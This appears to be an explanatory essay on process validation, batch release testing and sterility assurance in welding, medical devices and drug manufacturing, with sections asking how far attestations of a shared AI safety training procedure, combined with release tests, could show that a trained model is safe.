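# Process validation and per-unit release testing in drug manufacturing and aviation, and whether AI training runs can be treated the same way

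## Checking the process and checking the product

Makers of medicines, medical devices and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them, and they do so with two kinds of evidence. Product evidence comes from examining the finished item. For example, a chemist dissolves a tablet and measures the drug in it, or an inspector compares an aircraft part with its drawing. Process evidence covers how the item was made, such as the oven temperature, the operator's skill, and the record of earlier items that went through the same steps and turned out well. Regulators generally ask for both, and the balance depends largely on how much anyone can learn from examining the finished item.

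Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models can offer the same two kinds of evidence. They can test the finished model and document how they trained it. The training records would matter a great deal if states or rival companies agreed on a common safety training procedure, since each party would want proof that the others had followed it. Older industries have spent decades working out how much such records prove, and their products, such as welds, are far simpler than a language model.

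### What a weld hides

Welding fuses two pieces of metal with heat, pressure or both. A weak weld can look sound from outside because the fault may lie below the surface. A welding standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2023), lists tests that can find faults without harming the joint, including visual checks, penetrant dyes, magnetic particles, eddy currents and ultrasound. It also lists destructive tests, in which technicians pull a specimen apart or bend it. Ultrasound may reveal a cavity, but technicians have to break a joint to measure directly how much load it can bear, so they can't use this test on joints that will be sold.

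Engineers call welding a "special process", meaning that inspection and testing alone can't fully verify its output. Doxford (2025), in *Welding Management*, gives the internal integrity of a weld and the structural properties of heat-treated metal as examples of what these checks can't fully verify. *Welding Quality*, from the British welding institute TWI, also calls welding a special process.

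Manufacturers test a welding procedure on a sample weld before using it in production. According to TWI's *Welding procedure*, the manufacturer drafts a preliminary specification, a competent welder follows it on a test piece, and technicians test the result. If an examiner approves the record, the specification becomes the basis of the instructions for production. A manufacturer who changes an "essential variable", such as the type of material, the welding process or the range of thickness, loses the approval and has to test again. Welders also need their own approval, and under the European standard one way to keep it is to retest every three years.

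Nobody breaks the weld in the pressure vessel that goes to the customer. The case for trusting it depends on a test piece and on two claims: that the procedure reliably gives a strong joint when a welder follows it, and that the welder followed it this time. Either claim can be false while the other is true. The procedure might give a brittle joint one time in ten even if a perfectly kept log shows that the welder followed it, or the welder might skip a step in an excellent procedure.

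HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed past incidents and found 47 investigations in which weld quality was a contributing cause. It began the review after finding that offshore firms were inconsistent in how they carried out and supervised the welding of safety-critical parts, with consequences that included deaths. The count doesn't give a failure rate because it leaves out the welds that held. But checking whether welders followed the procedure could catch inconsistent welding.

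### The rule for medical devices

Medical device law makes this workshop logic a legal duty. The old American rule, section 820.75 of the device regulations, required a manufacturer to validate any process whose results "cannot be fully verified by subsequent inspection and test". The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) made clear that the duty did not cover every process. Inspectors first had to find out whether later inspection could fully verify the result.

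Section 820.75, the US requirement for device makers to validate processes, no longer exists. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on 2 February 2026, replaced most of the US regulation's text with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. In eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online copy of the regulation, section 820.10 requires manufacturers to comply with the standard, and the part that once held section 820.75 is empty. The duty to validate is now in clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485. BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, a trade article that predates the switch, compares the old wording with the international wording. Clause 7.5.6 covers processes whose output "cannot be or is not verified by subsequent monitoring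 or measurement", so that faults show up only once the product is in use.

FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a page of questions and answers, describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar" overall, but on this point the new wording is a little wider. The words "or is not" cover a manufacturer who could check the output but chooses not to, perhaps because checking every piece costs too much. FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the agency's new instructions to its investigators, lists clause 7.5.6 among the items to examine. For devices that need approval before sale, investigators must postpone the inspection if the manufacturer reports that it has not finished its validations.

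*Quality Management Systems* (2004), from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a voluntary group of device regulators and companies, has a short decision tree to help a manufacturer decide whether to validate a process or check its output. If the output can be verified, and verification is affordable and enough to remove unacceptable risk, the manufacturer can check the output and keep the process under ordinary control. If nobody can verify the output, the manufacturer should validate the process, or else redesign the product or process. The guidance lists sterilization, heat treatment and plastic injection moulding among the processes to validate, and manual cutting and the manufacture of wiring harnesses among those that checking may cover.

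The task force defines validating a process as establishing by objective evidence that it "consistently" produces a result that meets requirements set in advance. Most of the work is showing that the process is consistent. The manufacturer runs it at the extremes of its permitted settings, then repeats it under normal conditions to learn how much the output ordinarily varies. The task force calls knowledge of this variation crucial, because without it nobody can tell whether a process is under control.

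Validating a process this way requires making many parts. BONEZONE estimates that a typical validation, with two runs at the extremes and three under normal conditions, would use almost 300. For some orthopaedic implants that could be years of production, and BONEZONE suggests that a company making so few should inspect every part instead. That works when the property that matters can be measured without damaging the part, such as the diameter of a screw, but not when the decisive test would destroy it. A manufacturer with few units and no adequate test can neither validate the process nor rely on inspecting each unit.

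Validation also doesn't detect faulty design, since a validated process will consistently produce a badly designed device. According to the FDA's history of the rule, Congress gave the agency power over device design in 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls.

### Batches of drugs, and aircraft one at a time

Drug makers work in batches, or lots. A batch is the product of one manufacturing cycle, and the company releases or rejects it as a whole. The specification lists the properties the product must have, such as the amount of active ingredient in a tablet and the permitted impurities, with a limit and a test method for each. The batch must pass release tests before the company may sell it. Many of these tests use up the tablets, so the laboratory tests a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. That conclusion is more reliable if the process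 mixes and presses the whole batch evenly, so drug makers must also validate the process, from design to routine production. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) sets out the agency's principles for human and animal medicines.

In aviation, the regulator first approves a design, based on analysis and tests of a small number of aircraft, and issues a type certificate. A production certificate then covers the manufacturer's system for building the aircraft. Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which states that it conforms to the approved design and is safe to operate. Inspectors check each aircraft against the approved drawings and data rather than repeating all the design tests. This is much less work, but it can't by itself reveal a mistake in the drawings.

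### How a company makes a model

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, so that the outputs improve by a measure the developers chose.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast general collection. This gives it a command of language and a great deal of knowledge, but doesn't teach it to behave in any particular way. In post-training, the developers shape its behaviour. They may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens tendencies that lead to answers that score well. Post-training includes safety training, which is meant, for instance,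 to make the model refuse to help someone build a weapon.

A training recipe is everything the developers specify in advance: the data, code, settings and procedure. A training run is one execution of that recipe and produces one set of weights. The recipe leaves some things to chance, such as the random starting values and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices for a given run. The same recipe with a different seed produces different weights, and the resulting models may or may not behave almost identically. The spread in results between runs of the same recipe is called run-to-run variance, and it corresponds to normal variation in a factory.

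The comparison with a factory is weaker when it comes to copies, because two tablets from one batch differ slightly, while a company can make any number of exact copies of a model's weights. The variation that matters here is between training runs.

### What an attestation would show

Suppose several governments agree on a safety training procedure for powerful models, and a developer in one country provides an attestation, a checkable statement that it followed the procedure, which training logs or an outside auditor might support. Suppose also that the attestation is true and covers the exact weights the developer plans to release, with no further training afterwards. What does it show about the model?

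It shows that the developer did not skip the procedure, which is useful to a suspicious rival. But like a record that a welder followed the instructions, it does not show that the instructions reliably give a good result. Someone has to establish that from other runs. The parties would also need their own list of essential variables, since evidence from a small model trained on one collection of text may not apply to a large model trained on another.

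The value of the attestation therefore depends on run-to-run variance and on what release tests can find. A little arithmetic shows how the two interact. Let *p* be the share of runs that follow the recipe faithfully and still end in an unacceptable model, and let *d* be the chance that the release tests catch such a model. If acceptable models always pass, the share of unacceptable models among those that pass is

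*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If a recipe goes wrong in one run out of ten and tests catch 90% of the bad models, about 1% of the models that pass are bad. If the tests catch only 20%, about 8% are bad. If the recipe goes wrong in one run out of a thousand, fewer than one in a thousand of the models that pass are bad even with the weaker tests, so a true attestation is strong evidence in that case. These numbers are invented, and the hard part in practice is learning *p*. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs turn out well, a developer needs 59 runs in a row without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

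That calculation assumes that the developer can recognise a failure. A welder can do so by breaking a trial weld, which is a harsher test than the weld for sale can be given. Trial models don't offer this advantage, because testing a copy of a model does not harm the original, so any test that works on a trial model would work equally well on the one for release. Testing can still miss failures because there are far too many possible inputs to try, and some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only in rare circumstances.

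Repeated runs can still make up for a mediocre test. If one run in ten goes wrong and the tests catch half of the bad models, a single bad model has an even chance of passing. Over 59 runs, the chance that the tests flag no models is about 5%, so the developer would very probably find out that the recipe is unreliable. This works only if the tests catch the flaw some of the time. If a recipe produced the same undetectable flaw in every model, those tests would show no variance between runs, and the process would look well controlled.

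## A tablet made by a validated process

Suppose a company wants to sell a blood pressure tablet. Each tablet weighs 100 milligrams, of which 5 are the drug and the rest are inactive powders that give it bulk and hold it together. Workers blend the drug with the other powders, turn the mixture into granules and feed the granules into a press. A batch of a million tablets takes 100 kilograms of powder, including 5 kilograms of drug that must be spread evenly. If the blending is poor, some patients will get too much of the drug and others too little, even though the batch as a whole contains the right amount.

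Since the laboratory tests only a sample, the company also has to show that the process consistently makes similar tablets. FDA's 2011 guidance on process validation, which FDA still lists as final, divides this work into three stages. The company designs the process, qualifies it at full scale, and then monitors it for as long as it makes the product. The guidance is only advice, but US law requires validation. A drug counts as "adulterated" if the manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the tablets.

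### Stage 1: designing the process

The company first decides which properties of the tablet matter. In slides for a 2023 conference, FDA calls a property that must stay within limits a "critical quality attribute". For a tablet, these would include its strength (the amount of drug in it), its hardness and how fast it dissolves. A "critical process parameter" is a setting that affects such a property, such as the blending time. Scientists identify these parameters by varying settings in small trial batches and measuring the effect on the tablets.

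Scientists often need to vary several settings together. Long blending might do no harm to moist granules but break up dry ones, and a scientist who changed only the blending time could miss this. But testing every combination soon gets expensive. Testing two levels of each setting takes four trial batches for two settings and 128 for seven. FDA therefore suggests using a risk assessment to choose which settings to study. It doesn't generally expect companies to push a process until it fails.

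The result is a set of instructions with a permitted range for each setting. Small trials can mislead, because two kilograms of powder may not mix the same way as 100. The ingredients also vary between deliveries, and FDA acknowledges that companies generally don't know the full range of that variation at this stage.

FDA considers close control of the settings essential when the company can't readily measure the property it cares about, or when nobody can fully characterise the product or define what good quality means for it. Both are problems for a language model, though not much of a problem for an ordinary tablet.

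### Stage 2: qualifying the process at full scale

The company starts with the equipment. Engineers check that each machine works across the range of settings it will need, under a realistic load and with the stops and restarts of ordinary production. They also have to check the property that matters. FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), which the 2011 guidance replaced, describes a firm that made a solution for the skin using water from a deionizer, a machine that removes dissolved salts. The firm relied on the machine's indicator to show when it needed cleaning, but the indicator measured electrical conductivity, not bacteria. A disease-causing microorganism got into the product, apparently because nobody had tested whether the machine kept bacteria in the water under control.

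Next, the people who will normally make the tablets produce full-size qualification batches under normal conditions. Before they start, the company writes a protocol that sets out the settings, the tests, the number of samples and the results that will count as success. The quality unit, the department with the authority to approve or reject batches, has to approve the protocol. Afterwards, the company can't leave out a result unless it documents a scientific reason.

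During qualification, technicians take more samples than usual. For example, they might normally test ten tablets from a batch, but now take several at each of 20 points throughout the press run, because the powders can separate as the hopper empties. These samples show how much tablets vary within a batch and between batches. FDA recommends continuing the heavier sampling in routine production until the company has enough data to estimate this variation well.

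Normally, the company must finish all this before it sells any tablets. It may then sell the qualification batches if they are acceptable. In rare cases, FDA lets a company sell a qualification batch before it has completed the whole protocol. This is called concurrent release, and it is for drugs that few patients need, drugs that decay quickly and necessary drugs in short supply. Patients may have taken those tablets before later batches show that the process is unreliable, so the company has to follow up complaints quickly and reassess the batches it has already sold.

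### Why companies made three batches

For decades, companies usually made three qualification batches, though the 1987 guideline did not require this. FDA asked for "a sufficient number of replicate process runs" and mentioned three only in a footnote quoting an industry guideline on sterilization.

In Pharmaceutical Technology's *Risk-Based Thinking in Process Validation* (2011), James Agalloco, a consultant who had worked for three large drug firms, explains how three became the customary number of batches. An early draft of the 1987 guideline had asked for three, and some companies wanted two. An industry committee proposed replacing the number with "a statistically significant number of batches", but companies that were making three protested because three was not statistically significant. The industry's final comments didn't mention a number. FDA acknowledges in its *Questions and Answers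 on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* that the wording of its past guidance helped spread the habit.

Three good batches are weak evidence by themselves. They give 95% confidence only that at least 37% of all batches would be good, because 0.37³ is about 0.05 (the same calculation gave 59 training runs in the previous section). Thirty good batches would raise the 37% to about 90%. Agalloco, in Pharmaceutical Technology, treats 30 as the usual size for a statistical sample and shows that making that many batches would be impractical. In 20 years, he came across only six products that needed more than 30 batches a year. Some need one batch every 18 months, so 30 batches would take 45 years.

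In 2011, FDA responded by asking for more knowledge of the process instead of a fixed number of batches. It now sets no minimum and expects the company to have a "sound rationale" for the number it chooses. A company learns more from three average strengths of 99.8%, 100.1% and 100.2% than from three results marked "pass", and more still if its trial batches have already shown which settings change the average. Citeline's *Do I hear three?* reports that Joseph Famulare, a senior compliance official at FDA, told companies before the guidance came out that they could count what they already knew about a process. A company that has made similar tablets for years could therefore justify fewer batches than a company with an unfamiliar process.

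Agalloco thought that three batches were still about right, and that a company with strong development work could start selling after one. He argued that inadequate validation has more to do with inadequate science than with too few batches. That is plausible for the average strength, which good trials can predict. But three batches give a very poor estimate of how much batches vary. If batch averages follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Small trial batches can help a little, but the company mostly has to learn this number by making more full-size batches. Under FDA's compliance policy, the first few are meant to show that the process "appears to make acceptable product", which is a suitably modest claim.

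The European Commission (2015) kept three batches as an option when it revised Annex 15, the validation section of the EU's manufacturing guide, with effect from October of that year. According to FDAnews' *EU Releases New Process Validation Guidance to Reflect Risk-Based Approach*, companies may make at least three batches, verify the process continuously during production, or combine the two. They may no longer validate an old process from the records of batches already made, a method called retrospective validation that FDA had accepted in 1987. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the EU also dropped the custom of three successful runs for validating equipment cleaning, and that companies must now choose the number of runs through a risk assessment.

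FDA wrote in 1987 that validation "may have limited applicability" for a product that a company makes only once. The company would have to rely on data from that run and on tests of the product, and FDA expected both to be much more extensive than usual. A developer that trains one large model from a recipe it will never repeat is in much the same position.

### Stage 3: catching a drift while every batch passes

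The third stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as the company makes the tablets. Staff collect measurements from batch after batch and look for changes. A common summary of these measurements is process capability, or Cpk, which compares the spread of the results with the room inside the limits:

Cpk = (distance from the average to the nearer limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

To take an invented example, suppose each tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the strength on the label. The tablets average 100%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The nearer limit is 5 points away, so Cpk is 5/3, or 1.67. Then something changes, perhaps a worn part in the press, and the average drifts to 102%. The upper limit is now only 3 points away and Cpk falls to 1.0. If strengths follow a bell curve, the share of tablets outside the limits rises as follows:

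| Average strength | Cpk | Tablets outside the limits | Expected number in a batch of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.67 | about 6 in 10 million | fewer than 1 |
| 101% | 1.33 | about 3 in 100,000 | about 32 |
| 102% | 1.00 | about 1.35 in 1,000 | about 1,350 |

The first row is less certain than it looks because it depends on the far end of the bell curve, which the company could check only by testing millions of tablets. But the drift has clearly made the product worse, and the release tests would almost certainly miss it. Ten tablets from a drifted batch would average about 102%, well within the limits. Even if the laboratory measured each tablet separately, all ten would pass about 99% of the time.

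A control chart catches the drift because it compares the process with its own past results instead of with the specification. Suppose a technician regularly measures five tablets and plots their average. These averages vary less than single tablets do, with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45 percentage points. The chart's warning lines are three of these standard deviations either side of 100%, at about 98.7% and 101.3%. About one plotted average in 370 falls outside the lines while the process is unchanged, but about 93% do once the process average has moved to 102%. Staff would probably notice the drift at the first sample, even though all five tablets met the specification.

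Some drifts are too gradual to push a single point over the line at first. Companies can also investigate patterns, such as eight points in a row above the old average. If nothing has changed, any given set of eight consecutive points has a 1 in 256 chance of doing this.

Real charts are harder to set up than this one because batches usually differ a little even when nothing is wrong. If the company ignores those differences when it draws the lines, it will get constant false alarms. FDA tells companies to avoid both overreacting to single results and missing real changes, and recommends that someone trained in statistics design the system. Staff should also look at complaints, reports of side effects, records of incoming ingredients and the number of tablets each batch yields.

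None of this works if the company records only whether its products passed. FDA pointed out in 1987 that measured results can show a process slipping out of control while its products still meet the specification. An AI developer that recorded only whether each model passed its safety tests would lose the same early warning.

### Releasing a batch

A company with a validated process must still test every batch. The current US rule, eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution*, requires a laboratory to confirm before release that the batch meets its final specification, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The company needs a written plan for how technicians take samples and how many units they test. It also has to show that its test methods are accurate and reproducible. It must reject any batch that fails. It may reprocess the material, but the result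 has to meet the specification before anyone can use it.

The rule also requires statistical criteria for accepting a batch, because a sample can pass when much of the batch would not. Suppose a batch averages 96%, again with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 16% of its tablets are below the 95% limit, but about 18% of ten-tablet samples would contain none of them. A company can reduce this risk by considering the sample's average and spread together, for example by requiring the average to be at least three standard deviations from the nearer limit. This batch would almost always fail that test. Such criteria work for properties that vary smoothly across a batch, but a small sample can easily miss a rare defect.

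Test results alone aren't enough to release the batch. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the quality unit to review all the production records, including those for packaging and labelling, to check that workers followed the approved procedures. The unit must also thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy. For example, if 100 kilograms of powder yields only 900,000 tablets, someone must find out what happened to the rest, even if the tablets tested in the laboratory all pass. The investigation must cover any other batches and products that the same problem may have affected, and it is required even if the company has already shipped the batch.

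The record review is the closest thing in drug manufacturing to an attestation that an AI developer followed a training procedure. The first two stages of validation have already shown that the manufacturing procedure works, but US regulators require an ordinary tablet maker to run the laboratory tests even when its records are in order.

In the EU, a named individual, called a Qualified Person, makes the final decision on each batch. This person must have the education and experience the law requires, and certifies that the company made and checked the batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The company can't put the batch on the market without this certification.

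### Changing the process

Validation evidence applies only to the process the company validated. In 1987, FDA gave the example of a tablet maker that buys a different type of blender and assumes it will work like the old one. Workers keep to the old mixing times, but the new blender mixes the powder less evenly, and the tablets come out with significantly different strengths. The batch records would show no deviations, because the workers followed the written procedure.

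The 1987 guideline called for revalidation after any change in formulation, equipment, process or packaging that could affect the product. FDA also told companies to look for subtle differences in an ingredient when they change its supplier. Companies don't always have to repeat the whole validation. For the new blender, the company would qualify the machine and then the process that uses it, but it wouldn't need to requalify a packaging line that the change doesn't affect.

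Under the 2011 guidance, the company writes down the change, the reasons for it and a plan for carrying it out, and the quality unit approves these in advance. The company may have to go back to Stage 1 or Stage 2, depending on how the change might affect the product. FDA notes that the company must also notify the agency before making some changes. FDA's 2023 slides add that companies regularly requalify equipment even when nobody has knowingly changed anything, because machines wear out.

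### What companies do in practice

The best available account of how companies follow the three-stage model is *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), by the process validation team of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). The team reports that practice varies widely. Some companies that adopted the model early use it routinely, while others do the minimum that inspectors will accept. Companies have often made the most progress on monitoring during production. The model is harder to apply to older products, because companies may lack the development data that Stage 1 now calls for.

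The habit of making three batches has also survived. Most manufacturers sell in many countries, and ISPE says that many markets still expect three. Companies that use a risk assessment to choose the number often do more development work to avoid making a fourth batch. Most also put off the statistical analysis of differences between batches until Stage 3. Three batches reveal little about those differences, so the delay is understandable, but it means that companies often start selling a drug before they have a good estimate of how much its batches vary.

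ISPE also blames a shortage of skills, since few people understand both statistics and manufacturing processes. ISPE itself had to replace the first version of a paper on choosing the number of batches because of a statistical error.

These observations come from practitioners, not a survey, so they can't show what share of companies follow the model. The team also wrote ISPE's guide to the model and developed its training course, so its members may be more enthusiastic about the model than most, which makes their reports of patchy adoption more believable.

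A more serious example of poor process knowledge dates from 2018, when European regulators learned that some sartans, a family of blood pressure drugs, contained nitrosamines, impurities that may cause cancer. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) attributes this partly to manufacturers of the active ingredient not understanding their processes and products well enough during development. Inspectors also found that these manufacturers had investigated quality problems inadequately and had weak controls against contamination.

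Annex 15 is currently optional for companies that make only active ingredients, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) proposes to make it mandatory. The agency expects no critical impact on companies because the industry already generally recognises the principles. The sartan case suggests that some manufacturers recognised the principles but did not follow them well. The agency first planned to finish the revision in December 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026), but now plans to publish a draft that month and the final text in April 2028.

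The US FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on the tests companies run during manufacturing. Some companies now use computer models to monitor or predict how a process is performing. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues New Guidance On Current Good Manufacturing Practices For Drugs*, the agency recommends pairing these models with tests or examinations of the material itself.

FDA is also planning to amend the manufacturing regulations. Mondaq's *Root Causes*, a legal newsletter from September 2026, says that the proposed rule would clarify how to define a batch in continuous production, how to validate a process over its whole life, and what FDA expects of companies that make drugs in very small quantities. FDA had aimed to publish the proposal in July 2026 but had not done so when the newsletter came out.

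## Sterile injections and contaminated heparin: what release tests miss

If a tablet press drifts out of adjustment, most of the tablets in the batch are affected, so a sample of ten can reveal the problem. Bacterial contamination is often much patchier. One vial in a thousand may contain living bacteria, and that vial can kill the patient who receives it.

Injections have to be sterile, meaning free of living microbes. To test for this, technicians usually pass the liquid from each sampled container through a fine filter, put the filter in nutrient broth and wait to see whether anything grows. They have to open the container to do this, so nobody can use it afterwards.

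### How much 20 containers can show

Suppose a fraction *p* of the containers in a large batch is contaminated. A container picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* containers picked at random are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one contaminated container is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Guidelines from Australia's medicines regulator call for testing at least 20 containers from a batch of 1,000 or more injections (TGA, 2006). The table shows how often a contaminated batch would pass such a test, assuming the test always detects microbes in a contaminated container.

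| Share of containers contaminated | Chance that 20 containers all pass | Containers needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | about 3 million |

American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* (2026) quotes FDA's example of the 0.1% case, in which a batch of 10,000 vials with ten contaminated has a 98% chance of passing. The usual target for a sterilized product is one contaminated unit in a million, the last row of the table. To check that by sampling, a company would have to open about three million containers, far more than most batches contain.

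Testing more containers would also produce more false alarms, because technicians sometimes introduce microbes themselves. TGA reports that skilled operators in its laboratories could keep this down to about one in 5,000 control tests. At that rate, the chance that technicians contaminate at least one of 20 tests is about 1 in 250. If the batch meets the one-in-a-million target, the chance that the sample includes a contaminated container is 1 in 50,000. Growth in the broth would then be about 200 times more likely to come from the laboratory than from the product.

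A laboratory might therefore want to repeat any failed test, and until 1998 the British and European standards allowed this. But retesting also lets more contaminated batches pass. In the TGA's example, 5% of the containers are contaminated and the laboratory tests ten. The first test has a 40% chance of detecting the contamination. If the batch is rejected only when a second sample also fails, the chance of rejecting it falls to 16%. Laboratories may now repeat a test only if they can clearly show that the first one was invalid for reasons unrelated to the product.

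### How heat can support a claim of one in a million

FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) recommends that companies demonstrate a "sterility assurance level" of one in a million or better for a sterilization process, meaning at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit still contains a living microbe afterwards. Such an event is too rare to observe directly, so companies measure how fast heat kills microbes and extrapolate.

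At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same proportion of a microbial population every minute. Microbiologists describe the rate by the D-value, the time it takes to kill 90%. If a container starts with *N*₀ microbes, the average number left after *t* minutes is

*N* = *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*D*).

Suppose each bottle starts with 100 heat-resistant spores and the D-value at 121°C is one minute. After two minutes, an average of one spore per bottle survives. After eight minutes the average is 0.000001, so about one bottle in a million contains a survivor. Technicians can count survivors during the first few minutes, but they have to extrapolate the later values.

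Manufacturers can shorten the extrapolation by testing the cycle under harder conditions than it will face in production. For example, they might put strips carrying a million resistant spores in the load and run the cycle for half the normal time. If every spore dies, the half cycle has cut the population by a factor of about a million. A full cycle should then cut it by a factor of about a trillion, and the bottles start with far fewer spores than the strips.

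The calculation assumes that the death rate stays constant, that the heat reaches every bottle and that nothing gets in afterwards. NHSScotland's *SHTM 2010 (Pt 5)* (2001), a technical manual on sterilization, has a section on cases where the death rate isn't constant. Uneven heating can matter even more. For typical spores, a drop of 10°C slows the killing about tenfold, so a bottle that spends 15 minutes at 100°C instead of 121°C gets the equivalent of only about seven seconds at 121°C.

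FDA therefore tells companies to base the cycle on the places in the load that heat most slowly. Engineers put temperature sensors and spores side by side throughout the load, including the hardest places to sterilize, and check that the spores die as expected from the measured temperatures. They must also remove air from the chamber, because it insulates the load from the steam. Afterwards, the batch records must show that workers loaded the chamber in the validated pattern.

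Some laboratories have kept using spores after validation. *Use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids* describes putting two bottles of spores in the coolest known positions during every cycle. Staff then kept the bottles at 56°C for seven days and, if they saw no growth, took that as a sign that the cycle had worked.

Heat would ruin some drugs, so companies sterilize the drug and its container separately and combine them in a very clean room. FDA considers this method, called aseptic processing, appropriate only when the company can't sterilize the sealed product. To test the filling line, staff run it with nutrient broth in place of the drug. If they fill 5,000 containers and nothing grows, they can be 95% confident only that the contamination rate is below about 6 in 10,000.

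An article in American Pharmaceutical Review argues that nobody can prove an aseptically filled product sterile, even by combining this exercise with air monitoring and sterility tests. That seems right for a claim that only one container in a million is contaminated, since there is no death curve for clean-room mistakes. The article also credits automation and equipment that keeps people away from the open product with large improvements since 1986, when about one container in 1,000 was contaminated.

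### Releasing a batch without a sterility test

If a validated heat cycle provides much stronger evidence of sterility than testing 20 bottles, a company might reasonably ask to skip the test. Regulators sometimes allow this through parametric release, in which the company releases a batch based on the records of its sterilization cycle and does not test the finished product for sterility.

The company needs the regulator's permission and has to sterilize the product in its final sealed container. TGA also requires high manufacturing standards. Under FDA's 2010 guidance on parametric release, the company should know which conditions are critical to sterilization and control them in every load. The company also has to control the number and heat resistance of the microbes present before sterilization, and show that the containers stay sealed. Each load includes a monitor, such as a spore strip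 or a chemical indicator that responds to the sterilizing conditions. Under EU rules, if a load fails these checks, the company can't use a sterility test to justify releasing it.

A passing sterility test provides little evidence that a product is sterile. *Sterilization Assurance*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia (the American book of drug standards), attributes assurance to manufacturing controls, not test results. FDA took a similar view in a proposed rule on biological products (Federal Register, 2011), which described validation as the main source of assurance and testing as support.

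Regulators also act when the process evidence is missing. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures* (Jimenez, 2026) examined FDA enforcement reports from 2004 to 2025 and found that "lack of assurance of sterility" was the main reason for recalls of sterile drugs. A company may have to recall a batch on these grounds even if nobody has found a microbe in it.

Parametric release goes further than the record review for tablets, because here the records replace a test. It's the closest drug regulators come to accepting an attestation as proof that a product has a property. But they accept it only for sterility, and the company must still test the drug's identity and strength. This is possible because microbiologists have measured how heat kills microbes and engineers can measure the heat in each load. An AI developer seeking similar treatment would need an equally dependable way to predict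 the chance of bad behaviour that remains after a safety training procedure.

### The Devonport deaths

In March 1972, doctors at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, confirmed their suspicion that five deaths were linked. According to Hansard (1972), the record of British parliamentary debates, each patient had received a dextrose (sugar) solution through a drip. All the solutions came from one sub-batch made by Evans Medical.

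Evans had put the bottles through an autoclave, a chamber that sterilizes with pressurized steam. The Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport incident 50 years on* reports that, because of a fault, only the bottles on the top two shelves were properly sterilized. Staff took bottles for quality checks only from the top shelf. They found nothing wrong, and the company issued the whole batch.

Bottles from the lower shelf reached the hospital eleven months later. *Intravenous infusion of contaminated dextrose solution* (1973), a paper in The Lancet, describes experiments with bacteria from the bottles. At room temperature, some species multiplied to about ten million per millilitre in three weeks, then fell to between 10,000 and 100,000 after eleven months, close to the counts in contaminated bottles of the same age. At least four of the patients died of shock caused by bacterial toxins.

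Evans missed the contamination because it sampled from the top shelf, not because it tested too few bottles. According to Hansard, the MP David Owen told the House of Commons that the company had sent out 666 bottles from the sub-batch, and that investigators had traced 155 and found a third of them contaminated. If a third of the whole sub-batch was contaminated, 20 bottles picked at random would all have been clean only about three times in 10,000. But this calculation assumes that every bottle was equally likely to be chosen. Staff could have tested 100 more bottles from the top shelf without finding any contamination.

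The heat of sterilization also dulled the aluminium caps on properly sterilized bottles, while the cap on the contaminated bottle in the Science Museum is still shiny. Someone who knew to check the caps might have spotted the difference without opening a bottle.

The government appointed a committee under the lawyer C. M. Clothier to investigate. The committee's *Report of the Committee appointed to inquire into the circumstances* (1972) blamed "human failings" at Evans, from carelessness to poor management of workers and equipment, as Hansard records. It also found that too many people believed that sterilizing fluids was easy and could be done by workers with little skill or supervision. Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible, admitted he would have thought so too.

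Patel and Chotai (2011) report in *Documentation and Records* that operators at the factory had changed how they ran the autoclave and told each other, but nobody wrote the change down. Maintenance was inadequate, and workers regularly departed from the written instructions, often to compensate for faulty equipment. An auditor who read only those instructions would have learned about a process the workers no longer used.

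Owen was also worried about the 511 bottles that investigators hadn't traced. If a third of those were contaminated too, hospitals might have given about 170 of them to patients without anyone noticing. Joseph replied that hospitals had probably used the other bottles with no ill effects. He warned MPs that no practical system of inspection could catch every error.

Later rules address the mistake at Evans. TGA tells companies to test each sterilizer load separately, taking samples from several parts of it, including the place hardest for steam to reach. Patel and Chotai also say the incident helped bring about requirements to validate equipment.

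Another outbreak, in the United States from mid-1970 to April 1971, would have happened even with a perfect heat cycle. *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products*, a 2025 review, estimates that contaminated drips caused 2,000 to 8,000 bloodstream infections. About 10% of the patients affected died during the infection or soon afterwards. Investigators traced the bacteria to a new type of liner in the bottle caps made by Abbott Laboratories. The liners became contaminated after heating, while the bottles cooled in the autoclave.

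### A contaminant that passed the tests for heparin

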